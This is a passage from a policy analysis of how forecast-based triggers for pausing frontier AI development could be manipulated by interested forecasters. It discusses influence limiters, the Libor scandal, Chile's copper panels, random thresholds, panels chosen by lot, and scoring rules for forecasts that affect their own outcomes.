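In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and how high they put long-term risks. Weighting forecasters by track record would therefore be unlikely to favour either side of the panel, but it would also provide little evidence about whose forecast of a disaster to trust. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone could build a respectable record just by predicting that nothing will happen, and then make the same prediction about a disaster.

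A manipulator can also earn trust on questions she doesn't care about and use it to sway the forecast on the one she does. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed an "influence limiter" in 2007 to stop a similar tactic in online recommendations, where sellers create fake accounts to praise their own products. Applied to forecasts, it works as follows.

1. Each forecaster starts with a very small reputation. They report one after another, and each can see the pooled forecast so far.
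2. The new pooled forecast is a weighted average of the old one and the forecaster's report. The weight on her report is her reputation, up to a maximum of 1.
3. When the question resolves, her reputation rises if her report scored better than the forecast she was changing, and falls if it scored worse. The change is the difference in Brier scores multiplied by the weight she had.

A forecaster's reputation can't fall below zero, so the total damage she can do is at most her starting reputation plus the improvements she has made. A thousand fake accounts that each start with a reputation of 0.00001 can together do at most 0.01 Brier points of net damage.

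A Brier point counts the same on every question, which is a weakness for a forecast trigger. Suppose an employee starts with a reputation of 0.01 and knows exactly when her company will release its products. If the pooled forecast on each release date is 50%, she improves the score by 0.25 each time, and her reputation grows by a quarter. She has full influence after 21 such questions.

On the question that matters, the pool stands at 12%, which she privately thinks is right, but as the last forecaster she reports 2%. The pool falls to 2% and there is no pause. On average, she loses (0.12 − 0.02)² = 0.01, or about 1% of her reputation. She will probably gain reputation, though, because there is an 88% chance that the disaster doesn't happen, in which case 2% scores better than 12%. The limiter's bound on total damage still holds, but the damage happened on a question worth billions of dollars.

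A lower maximum weight would help. If no forecaster's weight could exceed 5%, she could bring the pool down only to 11.5%, although five people like her could still bring it below 10%. The government could also require a good record on questions about rare and dangerous events, where employees can't use release dates to win easy points, but there would be few such questions and they would take a long time to resolve.

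### Evidence without a vote

A government could ask insiders for what they know without asking them for forecasts. Employees would give test results, research plans and explanations to a panel of people without a stake in the outcome, who would then make the forecast. The biosecurity survey suggests that this information could change a forecast substantially. By the median expert's own estimates, learning of one test result would multiply the risk by five, and the panel could take that result into account without any OpenAI employee giving a probability.

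Taking evidence from insiders without giving them a vote is better if the evidence cuts the outsiders' squared error by more than the best possible weighting would. According to the weight formula, that weighting cuts the error by 44% if insiders have a four-point bias, and by only 19% if the bias is eight points. If insiders are unbiased, it cuts the error by 80%, and the government would probably do better to let them vote.

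Abaluck's proposal is a version of this, since his AI evaluators read a laboratory's files but its staff do not set the forecast. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They acknowledge that frontier laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, which they consider the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability. They also acknowledge that a laboratory may be reluctant to share these figures while its rivals keep theirs secret.

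One big advantage of evidence over a probability is that other people can check it. An employee who says "2%" may be lying or just optimistic. If she says that a model failed a virology test, the panel can ask to see the test. It can also ask her co-workers, and probably should, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about risk from the same data.

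But a researcher who has watched training runs for years may have a well-founded feeling that the next one will go unusually well, and be unable to explain it to an outsider. Letting her state a probability that the panel sees but doesn't count would capture some of what she knows. It would also give her back some influence, because the panel might well move towards her number.

Abaluck's design could also let interested forecasters influence the result indirectly. He suggests that laboratories could run internal prediction markets and require employees to trade in them with money the company provides. The prices would be useful to an evaluator, but they would come from people who own shares in the laboratory, so relying on them would in effect give those people a vote. One partial remedy is for the panel to forecast both before and after it hears from insiders, and to publish both numbers.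 The government could then see how much the insiders had moved the forecast and ask what evidence justified the change.

### Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a trimmed mean of reports from interested parties. It was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. For decades, lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages and company loans, and traders used it to settle derivatives. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow. For most of the 2000s the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight.

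The banks had a stake because they held derivatives whose value depended on the result. In its June 2012 notice fining Barclays £59.5 million, Britain's Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 requests between 2005 and 2009 from traders asking the bank's own staff to adjust its dollar submissions. The regulator also found that Barclays lowered its submissions during the financial crisis because a high one made the bank look weak.

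Trimming half the answers didn't prevent this, because a discarded answer can still move the average. Suppose the 16 honest answers run from 5.00% to 5.15% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 5.075%. If the bank at 5.10% reports 4.90% instead, the calculation discards its answer as one of the four lowest. But the 5.03% answer, which would otherwise have been discarded, now counts, and the average falls to about 5.066%. A trader with $10 billion of three-month contracts that gain from lower rates would make roughly $219,000 from that drop.

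Traders at different banks also coordinated their requests, and a trimmed mean is weakest against coordination. In December 2012, UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle accusations that included working with other banks and brokers.

Libor had another weakness that some AI forecasts share. Each bank stated the rate at which it *could* borrow, and on many days it hadn't borrowed anything, so nobody could prove its answer wrong. The Wheatley Review, which the British government commissioned after the Barclays fine, recommended that banks base their answers on real transactions where possible. It also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's answers, so that banks would worry less about looking weak. Regulators eventually gave up on the panel, and the main American replacement uses the interest rates on actual overnight loans. A government that wants to know the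 chance of an AI disaster has no equivalent transactions to use.

### Chile's expert panels

Chile has used a similar formula with apparently much better results. Since 2001 its government has based its spending on the revenue it would collect if the economy were growing normally and copper, its main export, were selling at a normal price. A finance minister who could choose those two numbers would be tempted to treat booms as permanent, so the ministry consults panels of outside experts. Each member of the copper panel forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.

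In a 2011 study of 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official budget forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially three years ahead and during booms. Chile's forecasts did not have this bias, and he gave much of the credit to the panels. That explanation is plausible, but Chile also had unusually disciplined finance ministers in those years, and one country's record isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the panels.

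Chile drops only two forecasts, whereas Libor dropped half, so stronger trimming can't explain the difference. The banks on the Libor panel made money directly from the result, while an economist on the copper panel gains almost nothing from a slightly higher number, since any extra spending is spread across the whole country. Chile's response is also gradual, because a higher copper forecast allows somewhat more spending instead of switching it on. An AI panel would look more like Chile's if it excluded people with large stakes but still took evidence from them, and if its forecasts fed a gradual response.

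It would still be hard to find panel members, because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Copper is easier, since plenty of economists understand it and have no stake in mining. Chile's finance ministry also organises the panels itself, although it has an interest in the result. The experts have no say over the target for the budget balance, which the government lowered from a surplus of 1% of GDP to 0.5% for 2008, and then to zero in 2009 during the financial crisis.

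## Random thresholds, gradual responses and random panels

In the panel of twenty, one supporter of the pause could trigger it alone at an expected cost of $32.40, because with a sharp threshold, adding 18 points to her report is enough to start the pause. A government can reduce her influence by making the action respond more gradually to the forecast, or by leaving her unsure whether her report will matter.

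### Drawing the threshold after the forecasts

Suppose the government collects the twenty forecasts and only then draws the threshold at random, with every value between 5% and 15% equally likely. If the average forecast is 9.1%, the pause starts if the threshold is below 9.1%, which happens 41% of the time. If the average is 10%, the pause starts 50% of the time. The supporter's 18 extra points now raise the chance of a pause from 41% to 50%, instead of from 0 to 100%.

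How much that helps depends on her stake. The table assumes she knows the other reports, believes the probability is 14%, and can earn up to $1,000 for accuracy.

| What the pause is worth to her | Sharp threshold at 10% | Random threshold from 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Reports 32%; the pause is certain | Reports 16.5%; the chance rises from 41% to about 42% |
| $1,000 | Reports 32%; the pause is certain | Reports 39%; the chance rises to 53.5% |
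| $100,000 | Reports 32%; the pause is certain | Reports 100%; the chance rises to 84% |

Under a random threshold, a forecaster with a small stake hardly lies, but one with a large stake lies more than before. The figures come from the formula for a gradual action. That formula applies here because a forecaster who cares about her average gain treats a 41% chance of a pause like 41% of a pause. Wüthrich and colleagues use the same reasoning to extend their results to decisions made by chance, so the limit they proved for gradual actions still holds.

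The random threshold removes the added risk when the honest average is already close to the threshold. With a sharp threshold, the accuracy payment needed to deter a forecaster with a $100,000 stake from exaggerating rises steeply as the honest average nears 10%. With a random threshold, a payment of $2.5 million limits that forecaster to a one-point exaggeration wherever the average lies within the band.

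Large stakes require a second defence, such as the cap that treats any report more than five points from the median as exactly five points away. If all ten interested forecasters exaggerate as much as they can, the pause is certain without the cap. With the cap, the chance of a pause falls only from 41% to 35%.

### Repeated draws

A trigger that the government checks every month needs a rule for how often to draw. If the average stays at 9.1% and the government draws a new threshold each month, the chance of a pause within six months is

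1 − 0.59⁶ ≈ 96%.

Even a steady forecast of 6%, which has only a 10% chance of firing in any one month, would probably fire within a year.

The government could instead draw the threshold once a year and keep it sealed. But each month without a pause would then show that the threshold is above that month's forecast. If the forecast reaches 9.1% without a pause, the threshold must be between 9.1% and 15%, so raising the forecast to 10% now has a 15% chance of starting the pause instead of 9%. After a month at 14% without a pause, the threshold must be between 14% and 15%, which makes it almost sharp again. A new draw every few months might be a tolerable compromise, if the government narrows or lowers the band to allow for the repeated draws.

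### Random thresholds in Italian procurement

Italy has used random thresholds to award building contracts. From 1998 it awarded most public works to the firm whose bid was closest to a kind of trimmed average, because the lowest bidder might go bankrupt halfway through the job. Conley and Decarolis (2016) explain in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* that this gives firms a reason to coordinate their bids and move the average, much as the Libor traders did. According to *Sophisticated Bidders in Beauty-Contest Auctions* (Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi, 2017), Conley and Decarolis estimated that cartels had probably affected at least 30% of the auctions they studied.

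In 2006 the region of Valle d'Aosta added a random draw. Officials calculated an average as before, drew one of nine evenly spaced numbers from the range of bids below it, and set the threshold at the midpoint between that number and the average. The nearest bid above the threshold usually won.

Galavotti and colleagues found that firms adapted, with experienced bidders aiming close to the lowest value the threshold could take. Firms with twice the score for practice and past accuracy bid 23% to 30% closer to that value. Practice under the old rules didn't help under the new ones. The researchers think the draw made collusion harder. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they had full data on only 28 auctions with the draw.

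A bidder tries to land near the threshold, while an interested forecaster tries to push the average past it. But a published band would probably become a target for forecasters too. If the band started at 5%, a developer facing an average of 5.5% would know that lowering it by half a point would rule out a trigger.

In 2016 Italy adopted random thresholds nationally. *Codice appalti il calcolo della soglia di anomalia* (2016), from the national builders' association ANCE, describes five methods of calculating the threshold, one of which is chosen by draw. ANCE had long proposed a similar system to stop bid-rigging. One method includes a second draw. According to ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority, part of the calculation is multiplied by a random number from 0.6 to 1.4.

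The rule attracted complaints. In 2018 the government consulted the public on 29 topics from the procurement code. Grosso, Prizzon and Rebaudengo (2019) report that the article containing these methods drew about 7.1% of all contributions, roughly twice an equal share, and that most of these asked for changes. The government later revised the criteria, but the revised text, quoted by Ciaravola and Giambruno, is still meant to stop bidders from working out the threshold's parameters in advance. No published study seems to have examined whether the national draw reduced rigging.

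### A ladder of smaller actions

A government can get the same average slope without randomness by spreading the action over several steps. The burdens in this example are invented.

| Pooled forecast | Action | Burden on developers, as a share of a full pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reporting duties | 2% |
| 8% | Outside audit | 10% |
| 10% | Cap on the growth of training | 40% |
| 15% | Pause | 100% |

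Like the random threshold, the ladder goes from no action to a full pause over ten percentage points. The audit at 8% may also show whether the forecasters are right before anyone has to stop training, which is an advantage unrelated to manipulation.

But each step is a small sharp threshold. When the average is 9.1%, the supporter of the pause can still spend $32.40 to raise it to 10%, which gets her 30% of a pause. At 8.1%, spending the same amount would gain her nothing, so interested forecasters would wait until the average was near a step.

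A sliding limit would avoid the steps. Developers could use 59% of their planned computing power for training when the forecast is 9.1%, and 50% when it is 10%. That works only if less training means less danger. If the danger comes from a single run, cutting total training by 41% may not prevent that run, and a 41% chance of stopping all training could be safer.

A ladder also gives lobbyists more provisions to try to weaken. A developer could accept a pause at 15%, which it never expects to happen, and lobby instead for companies to choose their own auditors at the 8% step. Once a growth cap is in force, the developer can argue that the government has already acted and should raise the threshold for a pause to 20%. Writing all the steps into one rule makes such changes easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

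Abaluck would require laboratories to get authorisation for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk exceeds specified levels. This requirement could serve as a lower step before an industry-wide pause, although he proposes neither a ladder nor a random threshold.

### Averaging over time

Averaging the forecast over several weeks makes a brief distortion less useful. A trader who distorts the market price for one week has to move it by 3.6 points to raise a four-week average by 0.9 points. Averaging gives little protection if the false price lasts, as it did for 60 days in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and none against a panel member who repeats the same exaggeration every week.

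Averaging also reduces lead time. If a test result raises the honest forecast from 6% to 14% overnight, a four-week average takes two weeks to reach 10%, and an eight-week average takes four. A government might therefore use a short average to start a pause, when delay exposes the public to the danger, and a longer one to end it, when delay costs developers money.

### Sealed reports

If forecasters submit their reports at the same time and in secret, the supporter doesn't know that the total is 18 points short. Suppose she thinks the average without her exaggeration is equally likely to be anything from 5% to 15%. Raising it by 0.9 points then has a 9% chance of pushing it over a fixed threshold of 10%, the same chance as with the random threshold.

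*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) uses this kind of uncertainty to design a lending scheme. In its example of what goes wrong without it, two people want the same loan, and a market gives them an 80% and a 60% chance of repaying. A trader believes the true figures are 90% and 89%. She is paid for making the price of whoever gets the loan more accurate, so she can earn more by raising the second price to 89% and leaving the first alone. The loan then goes to the slightly worse borrower. Earlier theory had concluded that such a market must sometimes choose at random to keep traders honest. York and colleagues show that sealed reports can replace the randomness, provided each forecaster is unsure enough about what the others will report. Their result assumes that forecasters have no stake in who gets the loan beyond their payments.

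Forecasters can also easily learn what the others are likely to say. AI experts publish their estimates, talk to one another and sit on the same panels for years. If the government announces that last month's average was 9.1%, everyone knows roughly how far the average is from the threshold. A random threshold avoids this problem because it can't leak before it is drawn.

### Panels chosen by lot

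A government can also draw the forecasters by lot from a large pool of qualified people. This matters most if it uses the median, which an interested group can control once it has a majority. If 30% of the pool share an interest, the chance that they hold at least three seats on a panel of five is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%.

The same calculation for larger panels gives much lower chances.

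| Panel size | Chance of a majority if 30% of the pool share an interest | Chance if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 17.4% |

If the government draws a new panel of 21 every month, the group has a 27% chance of controlling at least one of them during a year, and one may be enough to start a pause. If two successive panels must agree, the group has about a 0.07% chance of controlling both panels in any given pair, but the second panel uses up another month of lead time.

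Bribery also becomes harder. If the pool has 210 people and the government keeps the names of the 21 secret until they have reported, a briber has to approach ten people for every one who serves. He can promise to pay only those who are chosen, but he still has to make the offer to many people, any of whom could turn him in.

A random panel is vulnerable if interested parties can add people to the pool it is drawn from. Raising their share of the pool from 30% to 40% makes an interested majority on a panel of 21 almost seven times as likely. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) describes how larger bidders in Bangladesh set up several firms each to improve their odds in lotteries for small public contracts. A developer could similarly encourage its consultants and former staff to qualify as forecasters. Lotteries worked better in Ecuador, which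 has awarded small public works by an online draw among approved firms since 2009. Political connections had no effect on who won there.

Estache and colleagues also discuss a more extreme method, in which every committee member submits a decision and one is chosen at random to take effect. In the panel of twenty, four people believe the risk is above 10%, so the chance of a pause would be 20%, and no one could change it by more than five percentage points. The supporters and opponents would gain nothing by exaggerating, because their honest forecasts are already on the side of the threshold they prefer. But the government would rely on one person's forecast and lose the large gain in accuracy from pooling.

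Random audits could protect any of these panels. Estache and colleagues cite research finding that a high chance of an audit reduced the cost of roads in Indonesia, and that a greater chance of one reduced corruption-related irregularities in Brazilian municipalities. An auditor could find forecasters' undisclosed shares or payments, but no document will show whether someone who reported 32% believed 14%.

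### Checking that the draw is honest

Outsiders have to be able to check a secret draw, because whoever controls it controls the decision. For example, a developer, a safety organisation and the government could each seal a number from 0 to 99 before the forecasts close. Once the average forecast is fixed, they reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last two digits of the sum. If the numbers are 37, 85 and 62, the sum is 184 and the result is 84, which the rule could translate into a threshold of 13.4%. The result is random as long as at least one party chose its number at random and kept it secret. The rule also needs a penalty for any party that sees the other numbers and then refuses to reveal its own.

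An honest draw isn't enough if someone can avoid it. Madagascar's main port was supposed to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random, as many countries do to prevent corruption. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, found that 10% of declarations had been assigned in breach of this rule. They concluded that brokers were probably bribing officials to get the inspectors they wanted. Customs then handed the draw to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings of brokers and inspectors almost disappeared. Within months, customs computer staff were withholding 7.2% of all declarations from the outside draw, and the pairings returned.

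An official who disliked the likely result of an AI trigger could do something similar by postponing the draw or declaring a question unready. Fixed dates and a public list of questions would make that visible. The Madagascar study detected the cheating only because it could compare thousands of declarations with what chance would produce. An AI trigger might have only a few draws a year, too few for that comparison.

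### What a wide band costs

A random threshold sometimes triggers a pause when it shouldn't, or fails to trigger one when it should. The expected loss from these errors can be calculated in the cost-loss example, where a pause costs 10 units and averts a harm of 100. At a forecast of 7.5%, a pause wastes 2.5 units on average, and a threshold drawn from the 5% to 15% band triggers one a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.625 units. At 12.5%, the threshold wrongly lets development continue a quarter of the time, with the same expected loss. This is the largest expected loss for a single draw, about 6% of the cost of a pause.

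Doubling the width of the band doubles this worst loss, but it also halves the slope, which cuts the effect of small stakes on the decision to about a quarter of its previous size. On these numbers, a fairly wide band is worth the larger worst loss.

The trade-off gets worse if the government has underestimated the harm. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, letting development continue at 12.5% loses 115 units on average compared with pausing, and a 25% chance of that loss is nearly three times as bad as the loss from the pause. A government that is more worried about acting late than acting early could put the whole band below its limit, for example from 5% to 10%. The pause would then be certain at 10%, but its probability would rise twice as fast with the forecast, and an average forecast of 9.1% would start a pause 82% of the time.

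### Defending a decision made by chance

A company that has to stop work because of a random draw will ask why an identical forecast would have let it continue on another day. The best reply is that a fixed threshold is arbitrary too, since nobody can distinguish a 9.9% risk from a 10.1% risk, and a forecaster can move a forecast across the threshold with a small lie. A random threshold also leaves the decision to chance only when the forecast falls inside the band, and the government can publish its reasons for the band beforehand.

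This may not persuade many people. If forecasters put the risk at 13%, the randomly drawn threshold was 14% and the disaster then happened, the government would have to explain that it had followed the rule. Estache and colleagues note that people are often reluctant to let chance decide their fate. They suggest that this is why formal lotteries are rare in procurement while average-bid auctions, whose results are effectively random, are common. Experiments suggest that people mind less when the lottery is less obvious, but a government that hid the role of chance in an AI pause would lose a lot of trust when someone noticed.

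Random thresholds may also face legal obstacles. Italy's current procurement code, as quoted in Servizio Supporto Giuridico's *Sorteggio per selezione operatori economici in ambito lavori* (2025), forbids public bodies from choosing by lot which firms to invite to negotiated procedures, except in special cases where they give specific reasons and no other method is workable. A sliding limit on training would avoid most of these objections, so a random threshold is probably worth the trouble only when the action cannot be divided.

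## Paying forecasters when the triggered action prevents the event

When a pause prevents a disaster, the forecasters who warned of it look wrong. Suppose a forecaster honestly reports a 30% chance of disaster, the pause starts, and no disaster occurs. Her Brier loss is 0.30² = 0.09, while a colleague who reported 0% has a loss of zero. If the government pays each forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, she earns $90 less than her colleague. Her public record also looks worse, which may matter more to her.

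### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

When a forecast can trigger an action that changes the risk, sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose everyone knows that the risk of disaster is 20% without a pause and 1% with one, and the pause starts if the pooled forecast is 10% or higher. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high, because the pause lowers the risk to 1%, and any forecast below 10% is too low, because development continues and the risk stays at 20%.

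Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define a fixed point as a forecast that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once she has made it. The example has no such consistent forecast because the risk drops suddenly at 10%. If the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one. A random threshold makes the change smooth. With every threshold from 5% to 15% equally likely, a forecast of *F* percent starts the pause with probability (*F* − 5)/10, so a consistent forecast has to satisfy

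*F* = 20 − 19 × (*F* − 5)/10.

The solution is about 10.2%, which gives a 52% chance of a pause.

A question can also have several consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper predicts how likely a bank run is, and the bank's customers read the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper predicted 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would equal the prediction.

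Even when a consistent forecast exists, paying for accuracy may not produce it. With the random threshold, a single forecaster who reports 10.2% can expect about $909. If she reports 15%, the pause is certain, the risk falls to 1%, and she can expect about $971. Her forecast is 14 points too high, but she earns more because the pause makes the outcome much easier to predict. The government's offer to pay for accuracy therefore gives her a stake in the pause that she didn't have before.

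A larger panel weakens this incentive. If twenty forecasters with no other stake each try to maximise their own pay, they all report about 11.4%, and the true risk is about 7.8%. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that a prediction market comes close to a consistent forecast when each trader has little influence.

They also prove that for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-paid forecast as close as desired to a consistent one. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their example, it pays an expert millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-paid forecast that close. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating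 events, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

AI forecasters can also be trained without rewarding them for changing the outcome. The trainer repeatedly moves the forecast a little towards the probabilities that the previous forecast produced, treating those probabilities as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to a consistent forecast under suitable conditions.

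But a consistent forecast is not much use to a government deciding whether to pause. The 10.2% is a weighted average of the 20% risk without a pause and the 1% risk with one, and the government needs to know the two risks separately.

### Conditional questions

The words "if development continues" solve that problem, because the honest answer is then 20% whether or not the pause starts. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for different levels of future pollution. But if the pause starts, the question becomes void, and it is hard to decide what to pay the forecasters.

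What forecasters are paid when the triggered action prevents the event can determine what they report. Suppose the government asks one forecaster to estimate the risk if development continues, and will pause development if she reports 10% or more. If there is no pause, it pays her the usual $1,000 minus her Brier penalty.

| Payment if the question is void | If she believes 5% | If she believes 20% |
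|---|---|---|
| $0 | Reports 5% and expects about $953 | Reports just under 10% and expects about $830 instead of nothing |
| $910 | Reports 5% and expects about $953 | Reports 10% or more and gets $910 |
| $1,000 | Reports 10% or more and gets $1,000 instead of about $953 | Reports 10% or more and gets $1,000 |

A forecaster has a reason to understate the danger if a void question pays nothing, and to overstate it if a void question pays the full $1,000. Paying $910 works because that is what someone who believes the probability is exactly 10% can expect to earn without a pause. York and colleagues use a related idea for loans, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They choose a scoring rule under which a forecaster's expected reward is lowest when her belief equals the lender's threshold.

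Even with the $910 payment, she has no financial reason to distinguish a 20% risk from a 90% risk, since she receives the same amount for reporting either. The payment also gives a panel member who believes the risk is 14% a small reason to exaggerate, because she expects to receive $880 if development continues and $910 if it stops.

Asking for a second forecast, of the risk if there is a pause, gives forecasters another incentive to distort their answers. Suppose a forecaster knows that the risk is 20% without a pause and 1% with one. She expects to earn $840 if the government scores her on the first forecast and $990 if it scores her on the second. She therefore gains $150 from a pause, and she loses nothing by exaggerating the first forecast to trigger one, because the pause makes that forecast void. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of distortion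 for every way forecasts might influence a decision.

Voiding questions can even reward someone for causing the worse decision, as in the earlier example of two people competing for a loan. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, in which a trader believes that a market is too optimistic about solar power. She can profit from correcting it only if a company invests in solar, so she falsely claims that the alternative, wind power, has no chance of making money.

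### Taking every action some of the time

In Chen and Kash's solution, the government chooses its action partly at random. It must give every action some chance of happening, whatever the forecasts are, and after acting it must divide each score by the probability it had given that action. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* showed how to keep a single expert honest under different decision rules, and *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the method to markets.

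Suppose a high forecast leads to a pause 95% of the time, and development continues the other 5%. A forecaster who honestly reports a 20% risk gets nothing for that forecast if the pause starts. If development continues, she gets 20 times the usual payment, which averages $840. She can therefore expect

0.05 × 20 × $840 = $840.

If a low forecast had made development 95% likely to continue, the multiplier would have been about 1.05 and her expected payment would still have been $840. She can't earn more by changing the government's decision, so she does best by reporting what she believes. In the market version described in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, a share that would normally pay $1 would pay $20.

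Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question she will probably mark, they will neglect the rest. She can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the unlikely ones count for more.

A random threshold already provides the randomness the method needs when the forecast falls inside the threshold's band. With a band from 5% to 15%, development has a 10% chance of continuing at a forecast of 14%, so the multiplier is 10. At 14.9% the multiplier is 100, and at 15% the pause is certain and the method stops working.

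The government could reduce the chance of continuing without a pause after a high forecast, but it would have to promise larger payments. The table is based on an assumed risk of 20% without a pause and 1% with one.

| Chance that development continues despite a high forecast | Largest payment to each forecaster | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | 1.95% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1.19% |
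| 0.1% | $1 million | 1.02% |

A 5% chance of continuing adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk of disaster, nearly doubling the risk that would remain if the pause were certain. If the disaster would kill a million people, that is an expected 9,500 additional deaths, which would be absurd to accept for the sake of better incentives. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market must choose randomly to give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every action.

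They also doubt that decision-makers would keep such a promise, even for ordinary choices such as which software developer to hire. A government that drew the 5% would have to let companies continue work that its own panel had just called dangerous. If forecasters expected it to give in and pause anyway, they would expect no payment and have no reason to be accurate.

The method also works only if forecasters care solely about their average pay, and many people would not value a 5% chance of $16,800 at $840. Nor does it offset forecasters' outside stakes. In the panel of twenty, the supporter of the pause who adds 18 points to her report still loses only $32.40 on average, because the larger payments are less likely.

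### Paying for good decisions

The government could instead pay forecasters according to how well its decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues describe a "utility score", which makes the forecaster's reward rise and fall with the decision-maker's gain. If the country loses 10 units from a pause and 100 from a disaster, the forecaster might lose $100 when there is a pause and $1,000 when there is a disaster. She then wants a pause when the government should want one, and nobody has to take a dangerous action to score her forecast.

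This approach suits a single adviser better than a panel. A single adviser only has to put her forecast on the right side of the threshold, so she has no reason to make the number exact. On a panel that averages its reports, someone who thinks the probability is 14% would want the pause and report 100%, while someone who thinks it is 6% would oppose the pause and report zero. The average would not be a meaningful estimate of the probability, even though each member was sincerely trying to help the government.

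### Compensating forecasters for the action

Boutilier's proposed compensation payments address forecasters' outside stakes, and the government could make the payments as soon as it decided whether to act, without waiting to see whether a disaster happened.

But the ordinary scoring rule he adds to reward accuracy works only because, in his model, the mayor's choice between a park and a banquet hall doesn't affect the weather. An AI pause is supposed to change the risk that forecasters are predicting.

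Chen and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that their model has the opposite limitation. It allows the decision to affect the event but assumes that experts don't care which decision the government makes. A government could in principle combine the two methods by compensating every stake and dividing every accuracy score by the probability of the action. The government would need to know each forecaster's stake almost exactly and be willing to continue dangerous development some of the time.

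If a forecaster would lose $200,000 from a pause, paying her that amount if the pause starts or charging her that amount if it doesn't would balance her incentives equally well. Charging would be cheaper, but Boutilier points out that experts who expect to lose money will refuse to take part unless someone can compel them.

### Forecasting a proxy

A proxy is something the government can observe whichever action it takes, and which is related to what it wants to know. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes that a decision-maker who has some private evidence should ask experts to predict it. The decision-maker then scores their predictions against the evidence and takes whichever action looks best, without needing to randomize.

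A government could use a sealed audit in this way. Suppose the audit reports a warning two-thirds of the time if continued development would cause a disaster, and one-third of the time if it would not. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 20% should give the audit a

0.20 × 2/3 + 0.80 × 1/3 = 40%

chance of reporting a warning. The government can work backwards from the 40% to the 20%, and it can pay her as soon as it opens the audit.

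A weak proxy also weakens the incentive to be accurate. In this example, a ten-point error about the disaster becomes a 3.3-point error about the audit, so the penalty falls to a ninth of what it was. The supporter's 18-point exaggeration would cost her $3.60 instead of $32.40, unless the government made the payments nine times as large.

The government also has to know how often the audit is right, but there are no past AI disasters to check it against. It must keep the result secret from the forecasters, which is difficult if the developer's staff helped to run the tests. The forecasters' evidence must also be correlated with the audit result only because both depend on the actual danger. If auditors and forecasters rely on the same misleading benchmark, the forecasters can predict the audit result very well and learn nothing about the risk.

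If the government has no private evidence, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting some from an adviser who receives a share of the government's gains, or from two experts it pays for agreeing with each other. The other forecasters must not collude with the adviser or the experts. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic version only in a computer simulation. The results suggested that learning programs could do about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information.

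### Forecasting nearer events

A simpler proxy is a public event whose outcome is settled before the pause can affect it. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who predicted only a short way ahead, so that new restrictions would have little time to change the numbers. Abaluck's validation questions could serve the same purpose if he chose ones that a pause would not affect. An evaluator can finish testing an existing model during a pause, but the pause might cancel the next model's release and void any question about it.

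The trigger could use a forecast of the nearer event. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if an existing model passes a dangerous virology test and 2% if it fails. If the government wants to pause development when the overall risk reaches 10%, it could pause when forecasters put the chance of passing at about 44%. It could then score every forecaster when the test result arrived, whether or not development had stopped.

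The hardest judgment then becomes how much risk of disaster passing the test implies. If a developer persuaded the government that this risk was only 12%, the trigger would not fire until the chance of passing reached 80%. Nobody could score the 12% or the 20%. The government can at least have people without a stake set the figure before anyone knows how the model is performing.

Some forecasters can also influence the nearer event. Wüthrich and colleagues describe an employee who predicts that a product will be late and then sabotages it to make the prediction come true. They cite research by Shi and colleagues showing that a decision-maker may have to pay a group of *n* forecasters up to *n* times as much to remove the incentive for such actions. For a panel of twenty, choosing a test that none of them can affect would usually be cheaper.

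### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome, so the government can pay forecasters the same day they report. It could split the panel of twenty into two groups of ten and pay each forecaster according to how close her report is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be honest and well informed, her best guess at their answer should be close to her best guess at the truth.

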